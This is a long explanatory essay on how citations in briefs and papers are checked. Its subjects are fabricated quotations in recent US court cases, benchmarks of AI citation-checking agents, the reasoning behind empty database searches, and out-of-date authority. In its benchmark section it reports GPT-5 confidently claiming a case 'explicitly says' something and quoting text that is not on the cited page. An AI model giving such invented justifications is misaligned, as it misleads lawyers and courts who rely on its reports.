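Thomas Dexter Jakes sued Duane Youngblood for defamation in federal court in western Pennsylvania. In 2025 Youngblood's lawyer, Tyrone Blackburn, asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that Jakes's complaint did not identify the defamatory statements clearly enough. Blackburn wrote that in *Blackwell v. Eskin*, the Pennsylvania Superior Court, a state appeals court, had required plaintiffs to show the precise content and origin of such statements. He included a quotation and cited 916 A.2d 1123, 1128–29 (Pa. Super. Ct. 2007).

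The citation passes an existence check. *Blackwell v. Eskin* begins on page 1123 of volume 916 of the *Atlantic Reporter*, second series, and the court and year are right. Blackburn named the case in one sentence and gave the number only after the quotation, so a program, unlike a person, might have trouble pairing the two.

The next step is to look on pages 1128 and 1129 of *Blackwell* for the quoted passage, according to which the "mere incantation of harm or reputational injury" is not enough unless the plaintiff identifies the words and the speaker. If the passage isn't there, Blackburn may have given the wrong page, so the checker also has to search the rest of the opinion. With the text at hand, searching for "mere incantation" takes a few seconds. In *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025), Judge William Stickman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania listed this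 quotation among those Blackburn fabricated.

A failed text search doesn't settle whether *Blackwell* supports the proposition, because a court can adopt a rule in other words. Somebody has to read the whole opinion. Liu and colleagues report that it contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words or the speaker in a complaint, so the citation also fails the support check. Blackburn also cited *Blackwell* at page 1130 for a quotation about civil conspiracy, and Stickman listed that quotation as fabricated too.

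None of this shows that the proposition is wrong. Pennsylvania law may well require plaintiffs to identify the words they complain of, and Blackburn might have found a case that held that it does. Stickman did not decide the point. He refused to consider any of the arguments, struck the motion and the reply from the record, and ordered Youngblood to answer the complaint and Blackburn to explain why he should not face sanctions.

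Stickman accepted that lawyers may make creative comparisons and even stretch existing case law, but said they may not cite cases for propositions "for which they do not stand (or even discuss)". *Blackwell* is an easy case because the opinion does not discuss the pleading of defamatory words. If it had discussed this and adopted a narrower rule than the one it was cited for, a checker would have had to decide whether the citation stretched the case or misrepresented it.

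Jakes's side had spotted the problems before Stickman ruled. Blackburn replied that a LexisNexis document analysis had found a pattern of misquotation in Jakes's own brief. Stickman reviewed that brief and found no fabricated quotations or misrepresented cases. If the tool did report such a pattern, it raised false alarms, though we have only Blackburn's word for what it reported.

### An AI agent with access to the opinions

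To test automated checking, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and inserted errors in half of them. In one excerpt, they changed page 514 to page 511. In another, they changed "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions", which preserves the meaning but makes the quotation false. They added 300 statements of case holdings that language models had written for an earlier study, and checked each against Westlaw. Only 42 were correct. Across all 1,300 excerpts, 1,107 of 4,499 citations contained an error.

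In the main test, each model worked as an agent, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last, for up to 30 steps per excerpt. It could look up a citation in CourtListener, open an opinion, search inside it or search the web. It kept a list of every citation, quotation and holding in the excerpt and marked each as correct, hallucinated or still pending. GPT-5, which performed best of the five models, spent 46.6% of its steps searching inside opinions it had already retrieved. The small model Qwen3-8B spent 16.4% of its steps on this and about half on looking up citations. Most errors in real cases can only be found inside the opinion, so the difference in how the models used their steps probably explains part of the difference in their results.

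GPT-5 found 82.8% of the errors, a share known as recall, compared with 63.1% without the agent's tools. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 47.6%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 60.5%

If a set of briefs contained 100 such errors, the agent would raise about 174 flags, and someone would have to check them all. About 83 would be real errors and 91 would be false alarms. Some of the false alarms in the test were for real cases that CourtListener doesn't have. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained errors, and in briefs with fewer errors, an even larger share of the flags would be false.

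The table shows recall for the errors in real cases. The counts cover the whole dataset, while the percentages come from the 390 excerpts that Liu and colleagues reserved for testing.

| Error | Number in the dataset | Found by GPT-5 | Found by the other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a different case | 189 | 97.1% | 52.9% to 94.1% |
| Wrong page | 177 | 18.2% | 16.4% to 25.5% |
| Altered quotation | 167 | 82.6% | 32.6% to 67.4% |
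| Misrepresented holding | 416 | 84.0% | 49.6% to 55.7% |

Scores on wrong pages are low because the agent could often read the passage in CourtListener but couldn't tell which printed page it was on without the official page numbers, which Westlaw and Lexis have. GPT-5 did much better than the other four models on quotations and holdings but no better on pages, as one would expect if all five lacked those page numbers.

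The 84.0% for misrepresented holdings probably overstates how well the agent would do on real briefs. Of the 416 misrepresentations, 258 are the incorrect statements written by language models, each a claim followed by a single case. In a brief, the claim is usually part of a longer argument with several authorities, and the checker must first work out which words each citation is meant to support. Liu and colleagues describe the benchmark as a lower bound on how difficult verification is.

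### When the model has the right page

If missing page numbers were the whole problem, a model given the text of the cited page should catch nearly every wrong page. Verma (2026) ran such a test on fourteen model configurations in *Is this Citation on Point?*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. Each model received paragraphs containing real citations from court opinions and legal briefs, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation gave no page. The model had to answer yes or no to whether the source supported the claim, and give a reason.

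Verma altered the citations in three ways. When he substituted a case from an unrelated document, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When he substituted a case cited earlier in the same court opinion, they caught 74% to 93%. When he changed only the page, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The figures for briefs are less certain because that collection contained only 145 case citations with page numbers.

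GPT-5 caught 55.5% of the wrong pages in opinions and 77.0% in briefs, compared with 18.2% in the test by Liu and colleagues. The two tests differ in several ways, but the gap suggests that access to page numbers matters a great deal. It does not explain everything, because GPT-5 still missed about a quarter of the errors in briefs and almost half of those in opinions when it had the page.

One of GPT-5's mistakes involved a securities case about a casino owned by Donald Trump. The paragraph quoted the case as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context", which is on page 364. Verma changed the citation to page 371, where the court describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the case "explicitly says" something very similar, giving a quotation that is not on page 371. A lawyer who read only this explanation would have no reason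 to doubt it. GPT-5 made similar claims about the text in roughly two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed.

A simple text search of the cited page would have flagged many of these errors without a language model. In 92% of the missed wrong-page examples that contained a word-for-word quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page. A text search would also flag some sound quotations because of brackets, ellipses and scanning errors, but it still makes sense to run it first and use a model for the paraphrases.

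### Why the wrong case is easier to catch than the wrong page

According to Verma, the models check whether the source is about the right topic and treat a match as support. An unrelated case fails this test because almost any sentence in it shows the mismatch. But a different page of the right case usually concerns the same dispute and often the same statute, so to reject it, the model has to detect that one particular proposition is missing from otherwise relevant material.

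In an example from his easiest category, Verma replaced *Wesberry v. Sanders*, a case about the power of courts to review congressional districts, with *Bartlett v. Strickland*, a case about the Voting Rights Act. A model accepted the citation even though the paragraph quoted words that appear only in *Wesberry*. The substitution was supposed to be obvious, but both cases are about voting and redistricting, so the topic alone didn't reveal the error.

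The Sixth Circuit case that LawNext covered contains both kinds of error. The lawyers attributed a quotation about frivolous cases to *Adcock-Ladd v. Secretary of the Treasury*, which concerns where to look for the market rate when setting lawyers' fees. A reader who glanced at that opinion would have reason to be suspicious. The error with *Alvarez* is harder to spot because the opinion really is about false statements and the First Amendment. The reader has to follow its reasoning far enough to see that it supports the opposite conclusion.

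Verma's results may not fully apply to cases like *Alvarez*. When he changed only the page, the case still supported the proposition, but on a different page. GPT-5 may have recognised a well-known case and answered from memory. For instance, it accepted a wrong page of *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* but correctly stated the holding that a plaintiff must prove that age was the decisive cause. A model that makes this mistake might still notice that *Alvarez* held the opposite of what a brief claims. Verma acknowledges that his alterations may not match the errors that language models make in drafting.

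Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched. With this prompt, the models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in opinions, but they also rejected more sound citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 36.4% of the sound citations in opinions, up from 11.9%. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more likely to reject citations in general, but no better at telling wrong pages from sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 is a partial exception. It caught 51.5% of the wrong pages, up from 36.5%, while the share of sound citations it rejected rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

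False alarms matter because most citations in a careful document are sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations give the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on opinions with the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 would flag 18 of the 50 wrong citations and 39 of the 950 sound ones. GPT-4o would flag 30 of the wrong citations but also 332 sound ones, so a law firm would probably soon stop reading its warnings.

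Human experts don't always agree on whether a case supports a claim either. Three legal analysts labelled 23 citations from each of Verma's collections, and their answers matched the expected labels on average 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. One analyst disagreed with the expected label on about 30% of the citations from briefs. The sample is small, and some of the altered citations may have supported their claims by chance. Still, the question of whether a case supports a claim sometimes has no single right answer, unlike the question of whether *Blackwell v. Eskin* exists, which a lookup can settle.

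### Legal research tools and real cases

In 2024 LexisNexis promised that its AI research tool delivered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Read literally, this promises only that the citations are real. *Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, used a broader definition that also counts an answer as a hallucination if it falsely claims that a source supports a statement. The study tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, on more than 200 legal questions. The 17% to 33% hallucination rates that UNC Law Library cites use this broader definition.

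In an earlier test, researchers asked a Thomson Reuters tool why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. She had joined the majority, but the tool's answer attributed the supposed dissent to her concern about imported copies of copyrighted works. *Obergefell* is a real case, so checking that it exists would not have caught the error.

These results are out of date because the products have changed since 2024. The 6.57% that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1 is newer, but it can't show whether legal research tools have improved. GPT-5.1 is a general chatbot, and Liu and colleagues counted only citations to non-existent cases and citations with the wrong name. Unlike Magesh and colleagues, they did not count real cases cited for the wrong point.

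### How the Sixth Circuit treated misused authorities

Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, used one of these tools, Westlaw's AI platform CoCounsel, for a criminal appeal. His client, John Farris, was challenging the longer sentence he had received for a leadership role in drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft of the brief, and Howe then worked on it for six hours. The judges of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, became suspicious when they saw that the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

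*United States v. Farris* (2026) describes three quotations that do not appear in the sources Howe cited, although all three sources are real. One was official commentary on the sentencing guidelines, and the other two were cases, *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. The judges searched other authorities for the same or similar words and found none. They took this as a sign that Howe had not simply mixed up his citations or copied something badly.

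They also read the two cases. Howe had written that the court in *Washington* reversed a sentence increase, but the court had upheld it. A program could catch that error if its database recorded the outcome of each appeal. Howe's misuse of *Anthony* could be discovered only by reading the court's reasoning. The court did set aside an increase there, as Howe claimed, so checking the outcome would not have exposed a problem. But it did so for a narrow reason, about how to count the participants in a crime, that had no bearing on Farris's appeal. Howe also invented a quotation in which the court found no evidence that the defendant directed and supervised others, when the defendant had conceded that he did.

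The judges ordered Howe to supply a copy of every authority from Westlaw or Lexis and to explain any discrepancy with his briefs. This went further than the order for copies in *Mata*, because Howe himself had to compare the sources with what he wrote. Howe, who had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, admitted the errors and accepted responsibility.

Opposing parties can also catch these errors. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff pointed out fabricated quotations and misrepresented holdings in a federal prosecutor's brief, and the court checked and agreed. One of the faulty citations was to a real appeals court decision about an Army Corps of Engineers permit.

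*Washington* and *Anthony* are real cases, so Howe's citations of them would not count as fabricated under the *Jimenez-Fogarty* definition. But the Sixth Circuit held that citing real authorities "does not absolve him", because he had given the court false quotations and misleading arguments. It refused to pay Howe for the appeal, referred him for possible discipline and removed him from the case. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

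## What follows when the search finds nothing?

When a lookup returns no record, either the cited item does not exist or it is missing from the reference source, and the result looks the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues give the example of a real decision in the *Evans* litigation in Washington, D.C., 1996 WL 451054. CourtListener returns "not found" for that Westlaw number, just as it would for an invented case. To choose between the two explanations, a checker needs to know how complete the source is and how common fabrication is in the material under review.

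### The closed-world assumption

Reading an empty result as proof that an item doesn't exist relies on what computer scientists call the closed-world assumption, which treats anything a database doesn't record as false. People can usually make this assumption safely with a railway timetable, concluding that no train leaves at 9:40 if none is listed. Under the open-world assumption, a missing record leaves the question open, just as a neighbour may have a telephone even if the number isn't in your address book.

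The closed-world assumption, that anything missing from a source does not exist, is safe when the source lists every item of the kind in question. If the DOI registry has no entry for a code, the code is not registered, although the article it supposedly identifies may still exist. Printed law reports come close to this standard because every page contains some decision, so a lookup shows whether the cited case is there. No complete list exists for scholarship as a whole, which includes theses, working papers and small journals that no index has ever covered.

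Some checking systems make the assumption anyway. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, describe a set of cooperating AI agents that read a reference, search the web and scholarly databases for it, and label it "real" or "fake". They call a reference fake if the "global scholarly graph" has no matching entry, or if any field disagrees with the entry. The second condition is a product:

S = I(title) × I(authors) × I(identifier) × I(venue) × I(year)

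Each factor is 1 if the field agrees with the record and 0 if it doesn't, so a single disagreement makes S equal 0. The definition would work for a graph that contained every publication, but the agents can search only some sources, and the two labels don't allow for a real work outside them. Shi and colleagues criticise earlier systems for using too few databases and so flagging real references. They search more widely, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

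The *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers used a more careful version of the same rule, which CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes. The researchers retrieved the record that each reference's identifier led to and compared it with the reference. If the two differed and further filters did not explain why, the researchers searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four had the work. If it turned up under a different identifier, they recorded an ordinary reference error.

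The assumption is safer here because the researchers had one piece of evidence against the reference before they searched for it. Even so, CIDRAP gives the system's precision as 91%, so about 9 in every 100 of its detections were wrong. According to Badalova and Mayr, the audit verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, about 97.1 million out of 125.6 million, so it would have missed a fabricated reference with no identifier.

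### The probability of fabrication after an empty result

Three quantities determine how much an empty result should worry a checker. Let p be the share of citations that are fabricated, c the coverage (the chance that a search finds a real item), and f the false-match rate (the chance that a search reports a record for a fabricated one). A fabricated citation produces an empty result with probability 1 − f, and a real one does so with probability 1 − c. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a citation is fabricated when the search finds nothing:

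P(fabricated | nothing found) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of citations are fabricated, the database contains 95% of the real works cited, and 1% of fabricated citations wrongly match a record. Of 10,000 citations, 200 are fabricated, and 198 of those return nothing. Of the 9,800 real citations, 490 also return nothing because the database doesn't contain the works. About 29% of the 688 empty results are therefore fabrications. If coverage rises to 99.9%, only about 10 real citations return nothing, and about 95% of the empty results are fabrications.

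Most of the empty results in this example concern real works, even though the database has 95% coverage. An empty result makes fabrication more likely than not only if, among the citations the database fails to find, the fabricated ones outnumber the real ones. When fabrication is rare, this requires a nearly complete database.

A successful search is far more informative than a failed one at the same coverage. The source returns a record for 9,310 of the real citations and 2 of the fabricated ones, so someone who finds a record can be almost certain that the work exists.

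The probability of fabrication also depends heavily on p, the share of citations that are fabricated. If half are fabricated and coverage is still 95%, the probability after an empty result is about 95%. A checker who knows that a chatbot wrote the whole reference list from memory can therefore conclude that a missing citation is probably fabricated, which would be reckless if a careful librarian had compiled the list.

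Data from Liu and colleagues give an estimate of CourtListener's real coverage. They extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs written before lawyers were using language models, and CourtListener lacked 2,854 of them. Nearly all 27,949 were presumably real, so coverage was about 90%. With p and f as before, only about 17% of the citations that returned nothing would be fabricated.

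Coverage differs greatly between kinds of citation, so the right value of c to use is the one for the kind being checked, not that average. Most of the 2,854 missing citations had only a Westlaw or Lexis number. Coverage of such citations may be close to zero, and if so, an empty result leaves the probability of fabrication at its starting value of about 2%. Coverage of citations to printed reporters must be well above 90%, so an empty result for one of them is much stronger evidence of fabrication.

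Coverage also distorts published hallucination rates. In the example with 95% coverage, an auditor who counts every empty result as a fabrication would report a rate of 6.9% when the true rate is 2%. With 90% coverage, the same auditor would report 11.8%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) makes the same point about legal citations in its subtitle, "Graph Coverage Determines Reported LLM Hallucination Rates in Law".

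Searching a second source helps if it holds works the first one lacks. For this reason, Abbonato designed CheckIfExist to search Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex when Crossref returns no good match. If two sources each covered 95% of real works and their gaps were unrelated, together they would cover 99.75%, and the 29% would rise to about 89%. But gaps tend to overlap. A regional journal that registers no DOIs is likely to be missing from several indexes for that reason, and a second source with exactly the same gaps as the first adds nothing.

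### Real cases missing from CourtListener

Liu and colleagues compared AI agents on test excerpts that included 129 correct citations CourtListener could not find. Any agent that flagged one of these as hallucinated was wrong. The table compares how often each model made this mistake with how much of its work was web searching.

| Model | Share of steps spent on web searches | Share of the 129 real citations flagged |
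|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 65.9% |

Among the five models, those that searched the web more always flagged fewer of these citations. Five models are too few to prove that searching caused this, but the pattern fits what Liu and colleagues saw in the agents' logs. The weaker models tended to treat absence from CourtListener as evidence of hallucination, which is the closed-world assumption applied to a source with known gaps. GPT-5 usually looked elsewhere and left the question open if it found nothing conclusive.

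In the *Evans* example, GPT-5 first recorded that CourtListener might not cover the Westlaw number. It then searched the web and found a court document in a civil rights archive that gave the same number with the name Joy Evans. It accepted the citation as genuine but kept the court's holding and the page reference marked as pending.

A second case, *Alamar Ranch v. County of Boise*, took longer. Searches for the name and Westlaw number turned up the lawsuit but not the decision. GPT-5 eventually searched for what the brief claimed the decision said, and found the decision on a government website. Its date matched the one in the brief, so GPT-5 concluded that the Westlaw number was probably right, though it had found no document that connected the number to the decision.

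GPT-5 did not flag 98 of the 129 citations, but the paper gives two different breakdowns of them. According to the main text, GPT-5 verified 24 and left 60 pending or unclear. According to the appendix, it verified 41, left 40 pending and never checked the rest, typically because they had unusual formats or came from sources such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. On either account, GPT-5 avoided many false accusations by withholding judgement, and confirmed fewer than half of the 98.

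Liu and colleagues altered only citations that CourtListener could find, so every citation in the missing group was real. An agent that never flagged anything would have scored a perfect 0% on these 129. The test therefore can't show how often GPT-5 would fail to flag an invented Westlaw number, like those given for two of the six fake decisions in *Mata*. GPT-5 did catch every non-existent citation in the main test, but the researchers had made those by changing the volume, reporter or page to implausible values.

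Looking elsewhere also takes time. The agent reached its limit of 30 steps on 36.7% of the excerpts, partly because it often repeated a search that had already failed. These figures come from the May 2026 version of the paper. Liu and colleagues report slightly different overall scores for GPT-5 in a June version, so the counts for the missing citations may have changed too.

### Counting fabricated references without labelling any

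Researchers can estimate how many references are fabricated without judging each one. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, published in May 2026, covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers come from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

The researchers extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index they had built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. They read many of the unmatched references and found that most were non-academic sources, such as news items, or had titles the software had extracted incorrectly. They used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove the non-academic items, which cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%. Extracting the remaining titles again and repeating the search reduced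 it to 1.54%.

About two-thirds of the original failures thus disappeared without any new database. So c in the calculation above depends on the software that reads the references as well as on the index, because a tool that garbles a title will fail to find a work that the index holds.

Finally, the researchers looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if it had a clear match there, or if several papers consistently cited a work with that title. The second rule can let through ghost references that have spread from one bibliography to another.

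Some references still unmatched after all these steps were real works. The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the earlier failures came mostly from formatting problems and works outside the main databases. The researchers therefore used the earlier rate as a baseline and attributed only the excess to language models.

Suppose that 500 of every 100,000 references had no match before 2023 and 800 have no match now. The excess of 300 is the estimated number of fabricated references. Nobody can say which 300 of the 800 are fabricated, but the estimate doesn't depend on identifying them. An auditor who called all 800 fabricated would be wrong about 500 of them.

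By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv (3,353 that month), 0.21% on bioRxiv (478), 1.91% on SSRN (767) and 0.27% in PubMed Central (8,140), for a total of 12,738 references. The PubMed Central count implies about 3 million references a month, so it is presumably an estimate for the whole archive, not just the 10% sample. The data stop in August, so the researchers assumed that the trends continued to the end of the year and added up the months to get 146,932 for 2025, an average of about 12,200 a month.

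The method assumes that the baseline would have stayed the same without language models. That assumption could be wrong if authors started citing more websites or obscure journals, or if databases had not yet indexed the newest works when the researchers searched. References in an August 2025 paper had had only months to enter the indexes, compared with years for those in a 2020 paper. But the researchers found more unmatched references in the fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier use of language models, and slow indexing alone would not explain that pattern. They also report consistent results from other versions of the analysis. They consider their figure a lower bound, because they checked only titles and allowed for differences in spelling and format.

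The same data suggest that existing safeguards catch few of these references. An estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, whose job is not to audit bibliographies. The researchers also found the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions.

The excess can help an archive or publisher judge how large its problem is, but it is no use to an editor deciding whether to write to an author about a single unmatched reference in a manuscript.

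### How often checking tools flag sound references

Editors in that position can use a growing number of checking tools. The table gives the full results of Badalova and Mayr's comparison, published in July 2026. "Problematic" includes wrong DOIs and mismatched authors as well as works that could not be found. The last column is calculated from the counts.

| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
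|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

No more than about half of any tool's flags were correct. HalRef flagged 73% of the problematic references and 75% of the sound ones, so in this test its flags did not help distinguish between them. The test may understate HalRef's accuracy, because the tool is designed for papers in the layout of one computational linguistics conference.

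Almost a third of the references in the test were problematic, far more than in ordinary papers. If only 2% were, and Hallucinator's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 176 of the 200 problematic references in a set of 10,000 and about 3,865 of the 9,800 sound ones, so about 4% of its flags would be right. The formula for empty results also shows that most alarms are false when problems are rare, but these tools do worse than its 29% because they also flag references that they misread or match to the wrong record.

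### Found, contradicted or undetermined

Some of this trouble comes from forcing every result into "real" or "fake". A better design would give one of three answers. "Found" means the source has a record matching the citation. "Contradicted" means a record conflicts with the citation, or the source has a complete list of such items and the cited one isn't on it. "Undetermined" covers everything else, including an empty result from an incomplete source.

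*Varghese*, the invented decision in *Mata*, is contradicted because the cited page belongs to a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*. The references that the *Lancet* audit counted as fabricated had identifiers that did not lead to the works they named, so the evidence against them was also more than an empty search. *Evans* was undetermined when the CourtListener search found nothing, but a web search then found it. When a search of a bibliographic index does not find a 1970s regional journal article, the citation stays undetermined until somebody locates a copy or confirms from a complete run of the journal that it printed no such article.

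"Contradicted" describes the citation and doesn't mean that its author invented anything. The brief that cited *Vela v. City of Houston* with one wrong digit would get the same result, so someone still has to look for an innocent explanation.

Hallucinator already reports "verified", "not found" or "mismatch", which is close to this design. A middle category is only as good as its definition, however, as a study from March 2026 shows. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four language models to write short academic texts with references, without letting them search for sources. They looked up the resulting 17,443 citations in Crossref and Semantic Scholar and scored the best match for each:

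s = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each component runs from 0 to 1. A citation was labeled "Existing" if it scored at least 0.85, "Unresolved" if it scored from 0.60 up to 0.85, and "Fabricated" if it scored lower. A citation was also labeled "Fabricated" if the search found no candidate.

"Unresolved" in this study means a partial match. Suppose a model cites the 2021 preprint of a real article, but the database holds only the 2023 journal version. The title and authors match, but the year adds nothing to the score because it is off by more than one, and the venue does not match. The citation scores 0.80 and is labeled "Unresolved". An invented article with real authors, the right year and a title that is 80% similar to a real one gets the same label, with a score of at least 0.83.

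In all but a few combinations of model and prompt, 36% to 61% of the citations were labeled "unresolved". Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, but they could not settle the other 15. An unresolved citation may well be fabricated, but the label doesn't establish that, since 43% of the sample remained undecided even after a search by hand.

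Their rule for empty results worked well in this setting. They checked 33 citations labelled "Fabricated", and 29 were in fact fabricated. But no model under any prompt had more than 47.5% of its citations confirmed, so p was very high. The rule would perform much worse on the bibliography of an ordinary article, where p is low.

When a lookup returns the third answer, "undetermined", the checker should ask for a copy of the work or a link to one. If "undetermined" were treated as "accepted", dishonest or careless authors could get away with citing an invented case with a Westlaw number or an invented article in an unindexed journal. A person who has read the source can usually supply a copy or link, and a person who took the citation from a chatbot usually can't. As *Mata* showed, the copy has to be traceable to somewhere other than the person who files it.

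The extra answer also creates work. At 95% coverage and with 2% of citations fabricated, a checker would have to follow up 688 of every 10,000 citations. An institution that finds this too much work can search more sources first, or follow up only the citations on which an argument depends. Treating all 688 as fabrications would take less work, but it would produce 490 false accusations.

### Who falls into the gaps

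Some writers face more of those false accusations than others, because databases have more gaps in some areas. Older articles and regional journals may have no DOI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that references to non-English journals and news outlets often produce false alarms, and its own method may miss real works from niche venues and highly mathematical papers. In law, the gaps include many unpublished decisions, which exist in a court's files and on Westlaw but in no printed reporter. A historian who works on provincial newspapers may have more references flagged than a computer scientist, even if the historian is more careful.

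Even small gaps in a source's coverage matter if one missing reference is enough to condemn a paper. If a paper has 40 real references, the source has 95% coverage, and the gaps are unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one reference is missing is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. At 99.9% coverage, it is about 4%.

Most of the fabricated references are spread in small numbers across papers that look much like honest papers with a few obscure sources, so an editor who acts only on papers full of unmatched references will miss most of them. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers in which at least half the references had no match rose by only about 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which some references, but no more than 10%, had no match rose by 3.6 points.

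Penalties for citing non-existent works are becoming heavier. Badalova and Mayr cite a *Nature* news report that arXiv will ban researchers who use hallucinated references. They also cite a statement on rejecting such papers from ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. The conference had found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers. Readers may rely on evidence that doesn't exist if a fabrication is missed, but a falsely accused author has to prove that an obscure work is real, sometimes by paying for access to it.

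*LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that, on arXiv, authors who cited non-existent works had on average 62.1% fewer earlier publications than comparable authors. A checker who therefore set a higher p for newcomers would be more accurate on average, but would also treat the same empty result as stronger evidence against a doctoral student than against a professor. Asking for a copy avoids this, because the checker can make the same request of both.

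In American courts, following up a failed search is hardest for people who represent themselves. Judicial opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service has them all. PACER, the federal courts' online records service, charges by the page, and commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 for a query, according to a law library's price guide cited by Liu and colleagues. When a free tool fails to find a case, a litigant who can't pay for another search may not be able to tell whether a chatbot invented the case, or to prove that it exists if it is real.

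CanLII is a free database maintained by a federation of Canada's law societies. It holds judgments from all Canadian courts, and its coverage is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. In 2025, an Ontario tribunal wrote that checking whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". For a recent Canadian judgment, it is reasonable to make the closed-world assumption that a case missing from the database does not exist. For an older case, a failed search does not settle whether the case exists.

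CanLII does not let automated agents use its database, so open-source checking tools can't search it. Liu and colleagues want CanLII to allow automated access, and they want American courts to provide free access to all reporters and to official versions of opinions. For now, a Canadian litigant has to search CanLII by hand, though its collection of recent judgments is nearly complete. An American can run an automated check against CourtListener but then has to work out what it means if the search finds nothing.

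## How does a check miss that a real authority no longer holds?

A database can reproduce a case perfectly and still mislead a checker, because the case may no longer hold. A brief may cite a real 2015 judgment and describe its holding accurately, but the citation is out of date if a higher court rejected that holding last month. The same thing happens when a legislature repeals a statute or a journal retracts a paper. These events don't change the text of the original document, so the citation still passes an existence check and a support check, and only a currency check can catch the problem.

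Courts rarely report citations to authority that no longer holds, and Charlotin's January 2026 entries include only two. These errors may be rare, or opponents may overlook them because an opinion's text doesn't change when it is overruled.

### The same lookup in February and in March

A lookup returns data as of some date, usually earlier than the day of the query. In this invented example, a lawyer's research tool keeps its own copy of a citator's data and updates it on the first of each month. The lawyer looks up the case *Dunmore v. Tilley* twice.

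| Date | Event | What the tool reports | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February | The lawyer runs the first lookup | No negative treatment | Yes |
| 3 March | An appeals court overrules *Dunmore* | No negative treatment | No |
| 4 March | The court posts its opinion online | No negative treatment | No |
| 12 March | The citator's editors record the overruling | No negative treatment | No |
| 16 March | The lawyer runs the second lookup | No negative treatment | No |
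| 1 April | The tool refreshes its copy | Overruled | Yes |

The tool gives a wrong answer for 29 days. The court takes one day to publish, the editors take eight to enter the decision, and the tool takes another 20 to copy the entry. A lawyer who checked the citator directly on 16 March would have learned that the case had been overruled.

The newest rule isn't always the right one either, because an old version of a statute may govern events that happened while it was in force. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tests five language models on 312 questions about German statutes. Without outside sources, the models often applied superseded rules when an amendment came after their training data ended. Web search did not reliably help, and it made them favour newer provisions even for older events. The models did much better when a retrieval system identified the date of the events and supplied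 only the versions in force then.

### How a citator reaches its signal

A citator lists the later decisions that cite a case, and its editors or software label how each one treats it. A later court may distinguish the case, finding that the facts before it are different and leaving the old rule standing, or overrule it, ending its authority on that point. According to *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016), the user sees a symbol, such as a coloured flag, followed by an explanatory phrase. LexisNexis's citator, Shepard's, picks its phrases from a fixed, ranked vocabulary, while Westlaw's KeyCite takes wording from the decisions. Kirschenfeld found Shepard's slightly more accurate, in an article that began as the winning entry in a student competition with LexisNexis in its name.

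An overruling opinion changes the law itself, but a citator's flag only reports the change and depends on someone's judgement. One editor may read a passage as criticism and another as a refusal to follow. A later court may reject one of a case's holdings and leave the others alone, so a lawyer who sees a red flag still has to find out which holding it concerns. A court can also contradict an older decision without mentioning it, which leaves a citator that works only from citing decisions with no citation to label.

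### Hellyer's comparison of three citators

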